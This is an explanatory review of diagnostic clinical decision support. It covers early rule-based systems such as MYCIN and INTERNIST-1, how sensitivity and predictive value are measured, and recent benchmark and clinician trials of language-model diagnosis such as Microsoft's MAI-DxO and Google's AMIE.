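# Clinical decision support in diagnosis: what the evidence shows about accuracy, use and low-cost diagnostic AI

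## What diagnostic decision support is and how its accuracy is measured

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses facts about a particular patient to advise on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Most systems work at the point of care, where a clinician sees the patient. The first date from the 1970s. Today, these systems run inside electronic health records, on phones and tablets and on wearable monitors, and some advise patients directly.

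Much of the decision support doctors encounter day to day has little to do with diagnosis. Drug alerts are among the most widespread kinds, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). When a doctor orders a medicine, the program compares it with the patient's other prescriptions and warns of any interactions. Other systems give reminders. One that the paper describes prompted intensive-care nurses to measure blood glucose on a schedule, and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar became rarer. Both kinds of software check a recorded fact against a rule that few people dispute.

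Diagnostic decision support uses a patient's symptoms, examination findings, test results or images to propose the disease that explains them. The output may be a yes or no about a single disease or a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the diseases that could account for the patient's condition, usually in order of likelihood. *Accuracy Evaluation of GPT-Assisted Differential Diagnosis in Emergency Department* distinguishes differential diagnosis generators, made for professionals, from symptom checkers, made for the public.

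About 5% of American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, according to an estimate cited in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Diagnosis in Primary Care* (Harada, Miyagami and colleagues, 2021). Despite this need, Sutton and colleagues found that diagnostic programs had much less influence than other decision support over the decades they reviewed, which they attribute to doctors' low opinion of the programs, poor accuracy, and the need to type in patient data by hand.

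### Three generations of software

*Three epochs of artificial intelligence in health care* (Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo, 2024) divides medical AI into three periods: systems built on knowledge and probabilities that people encode, deep learning, and generative models. The source of a tool's medical knowledge largely determines what it can answer and how it fails.

MYCIN, which a Stanford University group built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics, used medical knowledge that people had entered by hand. A laboratory needs a day or two to identify a bacterium, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor must treat on partial evidence. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, describes the program's two main parts, a knowledge base of medical rules and an inference engine that applied them to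 a patient. Each rule had the form "if A and B, then C". One rule was, in effect, that if the culture came from blood, the organism was a rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacterium and the patient had serious burns, then there was weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

The engine worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal, then tried to establish their conditions, using further rules if necessary. When it needed a fact that only the doctor could supply, it displayed a question. The doctor could usually answer in a word, which suited a program that could not understand ordinary sentences.

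Few of the rules were certain, so each conclusion carried a certainty factor, from −1 for complete disbelief to 1 for complete confidence. The *Pseudomonas* rule carried 0.4. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the program combined them as *x* + *y* − *xy*, so 0.4 and 0.5 made 0.7. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a later chapter of the same book, explains that the engine therefore had to try every rule about a hypothesis and could not stop at the first success. The chapter also reports that asking specialists to tell everything they knew proved useless, so the builders talked through difficult patients with them and drew out the rules one at a time.

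INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. It scored diseases, whereas MYCIN chained rules. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings, which took 15 person-years to build. Each profile lists the findings that occur in a disease and gives two numbers for each one. The evoking strength (0 to 5) is how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an import (1 to 5), which is how important it is to explain that finding in any patient. Experts estimated these numbers because the medical literature mostly lacked true figures.

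The program scores a disease by adding 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points for each finding that the disease explains, depending on the finding's evoking strength. It subtracts 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points for each expected finding that the patient lacks, depending on its frequency, and 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points for each finding that the disease doesn't explain, depending on its import. It adds a bonus if the disease is linked to one already diagnosed.

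This example scores alcoholic hepatitis for an invented patient, using the disease's published profile. A history of chronic alcoholism adds 10 points, spider-like blood vessels on the skin add 10, jaundice adds 4, and a characteristic protein deposit in a liver biopsy adds 20, for a total of 44. The patient has no fever, though most people with the disease do, so 15 points are subtracted. A finding of moderate importance that is unrelated to the disease subtracts another 10, leaving a final score of 19.

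INTERNIST-1 judged a disease by how far its total exceeded those of competing diseases. Two diseases competed if together they would explain no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. The program settled on the leading disease when its total was at least 90 points above its nearest competitor's, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs only in that disease. With a smaller lead, it asked questions. For example, if the top five or more diseases were within 45 points of one another, it asked about findings that nearly all patients with those diseases have, so that a few negative answers would rule some of them out. After reaching a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the diagnosis explained and began again on the rest. It could not represent time or take back a conclusion. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable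 for clinical use after it missed more diagnoses than hospital doctors had in a set of hard published cases.

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in 1984, uses a similar scheme and is still running. According to the hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, it stores a frequency and a strength of suggestion for each pair of disease and finding, an importance for each finding, and, for each disease, a rough prevalence and a measure of how much harm would follow from overlooking it. The user enters findings and gets a ranked list of diseases, with reasons for each and suggestions for what to check next. Because the ranking includes prevalence, common diseases rise to the top when a patient has only vague findings such as fever and anaemia, and a rare disease can rank too low to be noticed.

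The user must also pick the findings from DXplain's own dictionary, which takes judgement. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) had three physicians mark the findings relevant to the diagnosis in each of a set of case histories. In a representative subset, about half of the marked findings were marked by only one of the three, so two doctors could easily enter different findings for the same patient.

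The second kind of software, the classifier, learns from labelled examples instead of following rules written by people. Its developers collect examples, say thousands of scans, and clinical experts label each one positive or negative for a tumour. *Generative AI and medical oncologists* explains that the model adjusts its internal numbers on this training set, and that the developers then use a separate validation set to tune it and choose between candidate versions. A well-known classifier is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* lists it among the landmarks of 2016 to 2020, when such single-task networks were the leading approach. A classifier detects only what it was trained to detect, so a network trained to find diabetic eye disease will not detect a tumour in the same eye unless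 it was trained on tumours as well. It also gives no reasons that a clinician can follow, whereas MYCIN could display the rules behind its conclusions.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read clinical notes and answer in ordinary language. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains that an LLM calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the words before it. The model then adds a word and repeats the calculation. Because the output is text, developers do not have to fix the possible answers in advance, and one model can summarise a record, propose diagnoses and answer follow-up questions.

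Feldman and colleagues tested the March 2024 version of ChatGPT on the same cases as DXplain. They pasted in the case history, without translating the findings into a special vocabulary, and asked ChatGPT to respond as the discussant at a hospital conference, listing at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. They note that an LLM can give different answers to the same input and can state things that are false. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* adds that fluent wording may hide reasoning that the facts of the case do not support. Feldman's group has also had promising early results from combining the two systems, using an LLM to extract findings from a doctor's notes and enter them into DXplain.

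### How the advice reaches the clinician

The same medical knowledge can reach doctors through a system they consult, such as DXplain, or through an alert that interrupts them. Harada and colleagues describe a Dutch trial in 38 clinics that compared the two approaches for finding patients with abnormal blood fats. Over 12 months, doctors who received alerts screened 65% of the patients concerned, compared with 35% for doctors who had to call up the advice themselves and 25% for doctors who had no support.

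The effect of interrupting clinicians wears off, though. In a hepatitis B programme from the same review, clinicians responded to the alert for only 14% of patients, and the response rate fell from year to year. Sutton and colleagues call the general problem alert fatigue. After too many unimportant warnings, clinicians dismiss the important ones too.

With scans and other images, it also matters when the software shows its answer. Showing it before the clinician has looked may save time but raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The software can instead act as a check if its answer is hidden until the clinician has recorded an opinion. With either order, clinicians may follow wrong advice (overreliance) or ignore correct advice (underreliance). Over time, clinicians who work with a machine may also become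 less able to diagnose without it (deskilling).

Finally, the software may make the decision without a clinician. The American Medical Association (AMA) grades AI services for billing in *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026. According to LW Consulting's *AI in Healthcare*, assistive AI points out relevant information that a clinician must interpret, augmentative AI produces something clinically meaningful such as a risk score, and autonomous AI independently produces an interpretation or recommendation.

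An earlier version of the AMA's taxonomy, *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, set out three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a doctor must act before anything happens. In the middle, the software starts the process and alerts a doctor, who can override it. At the highest, treatment goes ahead unless a doctor takes the initiative to contest it. A stricter definition of "autonomous system" covers only software whose diagnosis or decision takes effect without a clinician reviewing it first, which excludes the lowest AMA level. Regulators start from a product's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the device is for and who will use it, so the roles a product may play depend heavily on that statement.

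### Sensitivity, specificity and the effect of prevalence

Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, the method researchers use to decide what the true diagnosis was. For the cases Feldman and colleagues used, the standard was a definitive test, the later course of the illness, or an autopsy. Often the standard is weaker, such as the majority view of three specialists. Researchers then count a correct diagnosis by the software as an error if it differs from the majority view.

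Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly classes as negative. A classifier typically produces a score, and its maker chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test flags more people both with and without the disease.

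A clinician with a flagged patient wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this person is ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group who have the disease to begin with:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

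Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 people take it.

| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 10 | 200 |
| Ill people flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Healthy people flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Everyone flagged | 108 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 69% |
| Ill people among those cleared | 1 of 892 | 20 of 740 |

The test is the same in both columns. In a specialist clinic, where one patient in five has the disease, a flag is probably right. In a general clinic, where one patient in a hundred has it, eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, although a negative result is very reassuring. A developer can therefore report excellent figures from a teaching hospital even if most of the tool's flags in primary care are false alarms.

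When a disease is rare, even a model with high specificity can flag far more people without the disease than with it. Harada and colleagues discuss a model that uses primary-care data to detect lupus, an autoimmune disease, early. Its specificity is 90%, but its sensitivity is only 34%. If one patient in 1,000 had lupus, the model would flag 10,024 of every 100,000 patients, of whom 34 would have the disease. It would miss another 66 patients with lupus.

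These measures fit a yes-or-no test. For a program that produces a ranked list of diseases, researchers usually report how often the right one appears among a set number of top entries, and the result depends on the number they choose. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right disease among its first 25 entries in 26 of 36 cases, and among its first five in 14. This kind of score also includes no penalty for wrong diseases on the list, each of which might lead to an unnecessary test.

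### From accurate software to healthier patients

The case for a diagnostic tool requires evidence that the software is accurate, that clinicians make better decisions with it than without it, that patients do better as a result, and that the cost is acceptable. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* describes a similar sequence, from better decisions to better care to benefits for patients. Success at one step does not establish the next, and each step requires a different kind of study.

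In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers run the software on cases with known answers and compare its output with the reference standard. Such studies are fairly quick and cheap, which helps explain why there are so many. Feldman and colleagues describe their accuracy study as a prerequisite for a later comparison of clinicians with and without an LLM.

Comparing clinicians who use the tool with clinicians who don't tests the clinicians' decisions. Researchers usually do this with vignettes, which are written patient cases, and randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the tool. Everyone sees the same cases and the researchers know the correct diagnoses, so a difference between the groups is easy to interpret. Some experiments include deliberately wrong advice to measure overreliance. But vignettes don't reproduce the pressure of other patients waiting or the incomplete histories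 that real patients can give.

The strongest evidence about effects on care and health comes from randomised trials with real patients, which assign the tool to patients, clinicians or whole clinics by chance. It also matters which outcomes a trial measures. Process outcomes describe how care was given, such as whether a correct diagnosis was recorded, while patient outcomes describe what happened to the patient. The Dutch alert trial reported how many people doctors screened and treated, which are process outcomes; heart attacks avoided would have been a patient outcome. Records from hospitals that already use a tool cover more people over longer periods, but staff, patients and treatments also change, which makes it hard to attribute any improvement to the software.

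In 1982, Miller and colleagues wrote that INTERNIST-1, once improved, would need a prospective clinical trial of its accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to patients. Cost has had the least attention, and Sutton and colleagues found cost analyses notably scarce in the decision-support literature. An economic evaluation, ideally built into a trial, has to count training, equipment, staff time and every follow-up examination prompted by a flag, as well as the licence fee. Even if the software were free, a clinic using the test in the table would carry out 12 follow-up examinations for each true case it found at 1% prevalence, and fewer than one and a half at 20%.

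## Tests of the software alone

For more than forty years, researchers have tested diagnostic programs on records of clinicopathological conferences. At such a conference, an experienced doctor called the discussant works through the record of a difficult case in front of colleagues and commits to a diagnosis. A pathologist then gives the confirmed diagnosis, usually from a biopsy or an autopsy. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes detailed accounts of these cases.

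Miller, Pople and Myers used 19 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital for their 1982 evaluation of INTERNIST-1. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses between them. The program found 25, the hospital's own doctors found 28, and the doctors who discussed the cases in the published records found 35.

Berner and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994). They gave 105 difficult cases, based on real patients, to DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. The programs listed the right disease in 52% to 71% of cases. Experts had also drawn up a list of reasonable diagnoses for each case, and on average the programs proposed fewer than half of them. Only 19% to 37% of the programs' suggestions were relevant. Still, each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts hadn't thought of but accepted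 as relevant.

### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis test

Both of these evaluations supplied the whole case at the start. A doctor meeting a new patient has only a complaint and a few facts, and must decide what to ask, which tests are worth their price and when to stop. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested those decisions by turning 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into simulated encounters. They work at Microsoft, which also built the main system they tested.

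Each case opens with two or three sentences. One case introduces a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs and shadows on his chest images. The player, either a program or a doctor, can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and answers the player. It releases a finding only in response to a specific request, so the player has to order a complete blood count and can't ask for "blood work". It does not interpret results. In pilot runs, many requests concerned facts that the published case didn't contain, and the reply "not available" was a clue that the line of enquiry wouldn't lead to the diagnosis. For such requests, the gatekeeper now makes up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed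 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means that the core disease is right and the patient's care would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves. They disagreed with the model's verdict on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

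The researchers also add up the costs. They count a set of questions as a $300 visit and price each test using the 2023 list of a large American health system. This penalises a player that orders every available scan.

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a set of instructions for an ordinary LLM. Before each step, the same model plays five roles. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and the second picks up to three tests that best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth argues for cheaper alternatives, and the fifth checks that the requests are valid.

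In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's o3 model settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the orchestrator, the model generated a question about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and the model then ordered a test for toxic alcohols that confirmed this, at a total cost of $795.

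These are the 2025 results. The programs played all 304 cases, and the physicians played the 56 most recent.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
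| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3. The orchestrator without a budget added about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and its clearer benefit with this model was a much lower cost. It improved the accuracy of weaker models more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. The costs are estimates from a price list for tests that nobody carried out, and they exclude such things as the time a specialist spends reporting on a scan.

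The physicians' score depends heavily on their working conditions. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors worked through a text chat with no time limit and averaged just under 12 minutes a case. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the answers to the published cases are online. The most accurate doctor got 41% of cases right.

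A primary care doctor would normally refer patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether it is fairer to compare such a system with one doctor or with a hospital's whole staff of generalists and specialists, but they do not answer the question. The answer matters because the claim that the software was four times as accurate as doctors depends on comparing it with a generalist working alone from memory.

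*Science* published a new version of the study on October 22, 2026, with MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's GPT-5. This version added a score for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the NEJM cases, physicians with references solved 36%, and physicians without them solved 22%. A cheaper setting of MAI-DxO scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

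The new version also covers more ordinary illness, adding 325 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records. All the cases are of patients whom the hospital later admitted. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes scores of 80.3% for the system and 46.8% for generalist physicians on these cases. The system's lead shrinks as the test comes closer to ordinary practice, but it remains large. Its score was nearly four times that of doctors without books on the hard cases, 2.3 times that of doctors with books, and 1.7 times the doctors' score on the emergency cases.

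The 83% came from one system using GPT-5, a 2025 model. OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### Consultations by text

The gatekeeper in Microsoft's test replies in clinical language, which patients rarely use. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an LLM system, takes a history directly from the patient in a typed conversation. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. The actors consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures of the consultation.

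Typed consultations may have put the doctors at a disadvantage, since few of them work that way. The patients were also played by actors. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that an actor with a script differs from a patient who doesn't know which details matter. It is an opinion paper, and several of the authors work at the company Atman Labs. They make a similar criticism of a later AMIE study of care over several visits, because its cases required much less reading through old records than real care does.

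Google has also tested AMIE in a clinic. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a feasibility study in which the system took histories from 100 urgent care patients some days before their appointments and produced possible diagnoses for them to discuss with a clinician. The patients had to have a single main complaint, speak English and use a computer, and a physician watched each conversation and could stop it. These precautions were sensible for a first study, and the result is evidence that AMIE can take a history from real patients under supervision. The study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, because triage staff had already ruled one out in every patient.

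### When the model has to find the evidence

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, on the charts of real emergency patients and published the results in *Science* in April 2026. Hoodline's *Boston's new AI hotshot out-triages ER docs, study finds* (2026) reports that they drew 76 charts at random and that the graders did not know which answers came from the model. At triage, when a patient has only just arrived, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in about 67% of cases, compared with roughly 55% and 50% for the two physicians. The researchers graded diagnoses at three points up to admission, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains, and the model's lead narrowed as the charts gained more information. This seems at first to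 show that LLMs do especially well with little information.

But o1-preview used triage information that clinicians had already gathered by questioning the patients and choosing what to write down. Sivanathan and colleagues stress this, and add that the model was not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much language models' diagnostic accuracy depends on someone else gathering the facts. Their 468 cases were spread evenly over six areas of medicine, such as heart disease and infections. About half came from medical examination questions and the rest from hospital records and published case reports. Fifteen models diagnosed every case twice, once with the full record and once with only basic details and the chief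 complaint. In the second condition, the model had to request the history, examination findings and test results from a simulated patient.

Every model was less accurate when it had to ask for information than when it had the full record, by 12.75 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate with the full record, fell from 65.2% to 49.4%, and one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by about half, from 47.0% to 23.3%. Zhan and colleagues link the losses to inefficient questions and to settling on a diagnosis too early. Many answers went from fully correct to plainly wrong rather than partly correct, so the models did not become more cautious when they had less information.

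The researchers also checked whether each model had obtained and cited the findings that justified its diagnosis. This measure fell by about 24 points on average, nearly twice as much as accuracy. A clinician checking the reasoning behind a correct answer would often have found part of the evidence missing.

Most of the 15 models were small or already old by 2026, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the newest systems. The method is still sound because each model was compared with itself on identical cases. Microsoft's results suggest that better instructions can recover some of the loss. In cases where o3 gave different answers with and without MAI-DxO, Nori and colleagues found that o3 alone had often kept its initial diagnosis, while o3 with MAI-DxO looked for evidence against it.

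A Harvard study by Arya Rao and colleagues, summarised in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), scored LLMs on five parts of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the diseases that might explain the patient's condition. Such a list is most useful early on, when it guides the next question or test.

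Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers simulated 1,000 consultations about headache and reduced the history to a fifth of the full information. The share of cases in which the models identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and their lists of possible diseases did not get longer. A sudden headache that peaks within seconds may be caused by bleeding around the brain, so a model that doesn't prompt for details of how the pain began can give an answer that fits the history it received but sends the patient home in danger.

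Models also tend to accept false details. When researchers added an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease to a case, models built their reasoning on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. On a separate benchmark of 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when researchers added one plausible falsehood. Real records contain copied errors and outdated diagnoses, and tests on clean cases don't show how a model will handle them.

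### Accuracy and dangerous mistakes

An accuracy score counts all wrong answers equally, although mistaking a cancer for a cyst may harm a patient far more than mistaking one harmless cyst for another. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, therefore had a radiologist label each answer option in 200 multiple-choice radiology questions by the harm it could do. They count a wrong answer as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. They count a high-risk error as dangerous overconfidence if the model also gives much the same answer when asked the question repeatedly.

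The researchers tested 34 models that a hospital could run on its own computers. They varied the material that came with each question. In two conditions, software first searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and added what it found to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over all the models.

| Material supplied with the question | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
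|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a search in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

The multi-step search gave more correct answers than the single search, but it also gave more high-risk errors, and dangerous overconfidence was as common as with no search. In a sixth condition, the researchers filled the model's input with as many retrieved passages as it could hold. Accuracy barely changed, at 74.0%, and each answer took 50% longer.

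Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on how a hospital sets up a model than on which model it picks, but their data support a weaker claim. The differences between the two searches are small, and accuracy and safety improved together in the largest change in the table, from no material to a clinician's explanation. The clinician wrote that explanation knowing the correct answer, so no hospital could supply it in practice. Including it also inflates the researchers' estimate that the supplied material explains 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, compared with 8% for the model family. There is still a strong case for measuring dangerous errors separately, because a hospital can't tell from an accuracy score how often they occur.

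The dangerous errors were also hard to filter out. On the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer when they had no extra material. Letting three models vote gave little protection, because all three models in a group picked the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. Checking whether a model repeated its answer would also help little, because the models averaged 94.9 on correct answers and 87.8 on high-risk errors, on a scale where 100 means the same answer every time.

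### How the choice of cases affects the score

The NEJM prints cases because they are hard and instructive, so a score on them measures performance on unusual disease. Researchers can also select cases in ways that make a system look better. In a study discussed by Sivanathan and colleagues, an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where the system's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of those below it. The study also excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a broadly uncertain diagnosis, the patients for whom a doctor might most want a second opinion.

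Models tested on published cases may also have seen the answers in their training data. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues kept their 56 newest cases out of development. Most of these cases were published after the tested models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for its 2025 scores. Later models may have been trained on these cases, so researchers need new ones for each generation of models.

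Studies in this literature usually give the software tidy input. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of medical LLMs, published up to early 2024, in which only 5% used data from real patient care. Even real records may be tidier than the information available in a consultation. In a test of another diagnostic system on more than 500 emergency cases, the researchers took each patient's history from discharge summaries that clinicians had already written, and excluded patients whose documentation was incomplete.

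The tests also include few healthy people. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false positives because none of the patients in Microsoft's NEJM cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. In their test, the only penalty for suspecting serious disease in everyone is the price of the diagnostic tests ordered. In a general clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause, doing the same would send many people for unnecessary scans and biopsies. The emergency cases in the *Science* version are more typical, but every one of those patients was ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the cases exclude people whom an emergency doctor examines and sends home.

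Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on actual patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

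## Experiments with written and simulated cases

An accurate program helps a doctor only if the doctor gets the right answer from it, recognises that the answer is right and changes a wrong diagnosis.

Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies from 2010 to 2019 that compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without software. All the programs interpreted medical images, most often of the breast or lungs. Of the 107 main results that the original researchers tested for statistical significance, 54 showed a rise with the software, 49 showed no clear change and four showed a fall. Higher is better on nearly all the measures, so the count leans towards benefit.

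Vasey and colleagues nevertheless found no robust evidence of improvement, because most of the studies were weak. At least half had four clinicians or fewer. Some researchers calculated significance by resampling the images, which shows whether the same few doctors would improve on new images but not whether other doctors would. In the median study, 44% of the cases had the disease, far more than in a screening clinic. Six studies used a typical mix of patients, and in one of them only 130 of 21,321 had breast cancer. Of the 20 results tested in these six studies, 16 showed no difference and four showed an improvement.

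Improvements were more common among less experienced clinicians. They were also more common when the software showed its answer after the clinician had decided.

### Advice before the first impression

Earlier work by Olga Kostopoulou's group gave a reason to offer advice early. General practitioners (GPs) who did not mention cancer after reading the opening lines of a case were less likely to diagnose it at the end. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues therefore tested a prototype that lists possible diseases as soon as the GP enters the reason for the visit (*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, 2017).

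The researchers recruited 34 GPs in London. Each saw 12 actors playing patients, six without the tool and, on a later day, six with it. When the GP entered "abdominal pain", for example, the tool displayed a list of possible diseases based on the patient's age and sex, with common ones first. It reordered the list as the GP recorded symptoms.

The GPs' working diagnosis was correct in 49.5% of consultations without the tool and 58.3% with it, an odds ratio of 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). The GPs also managed more patients appropriately with the tool (66%) than without it (59%). Consultations did not take significantly longer, and the GPs did not order significantly more tests.

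The result is less certain than the interval suggests because of two features of the design. First, academic GPs prepared the list for each scenario, adding suggestions from DXplain and a similar program called Isabel. The trial therefore tested expert-checked lists, which software would have to match in ordinary use. Second, the session with the tool always came after the session without it. Kostopoulou and colleagues found no significant practice effect, but they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each successive patient in the first session and 13% in the second. If improvement at that rate carried over between sessions, it could explain the whole difference.

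### GPT-4 as an optional aid

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a general-purpose chatbot. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 American doctors to two groups. About half the doctors were fully trained and the rest were residents, who are still training in a specialty. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and one group could also use ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases, and the median doctor completed five.

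The cases came from the 105 that Berner and colleagues had used in 1994. They had never been published, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Goh and colleagues avoided very simple cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced terms that would give away a diagnosis, describing "livedo reticularis", for instance, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

For each case, the doctor wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the answers on a 19-point scale:

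| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly faster either.

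The researchers also ran GPT-4 on its own, three times per case. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher (2 to 30) than the doctors who worked without it. Every doctor in the GPT-4 group whose transcript was available had used the chatbot, so lack of use does not explain why that group scored so far below GPT-4 alone.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors' prompts may have been the problem. When the researchers ran the model alone, they gave it the full case and all the questions in a prompt they had refined over several rounds. The doctors had no training in writing prompts and could type whatever they liked. More than half had never used such a chatbot or used one less than once a month.

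The scoring may also have widened GPT-4's lead by rewarding more complete written answers. Fifteen of the 19 points are for listing diseases and the evidence about them, and a blank earns nothing. A model can fill in every box in seconds, but a doctor with about nine minutes for the case may know why a diagnosis is wrong and not write it all down.

The trial also does not rule out a benefit for the final diagnosis itself. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, which includes both slight harm and a large improvement. The firmest finding is that access to GPT-4, without training in how to use it, did not raise the overall score by more than about 8 points.

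### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

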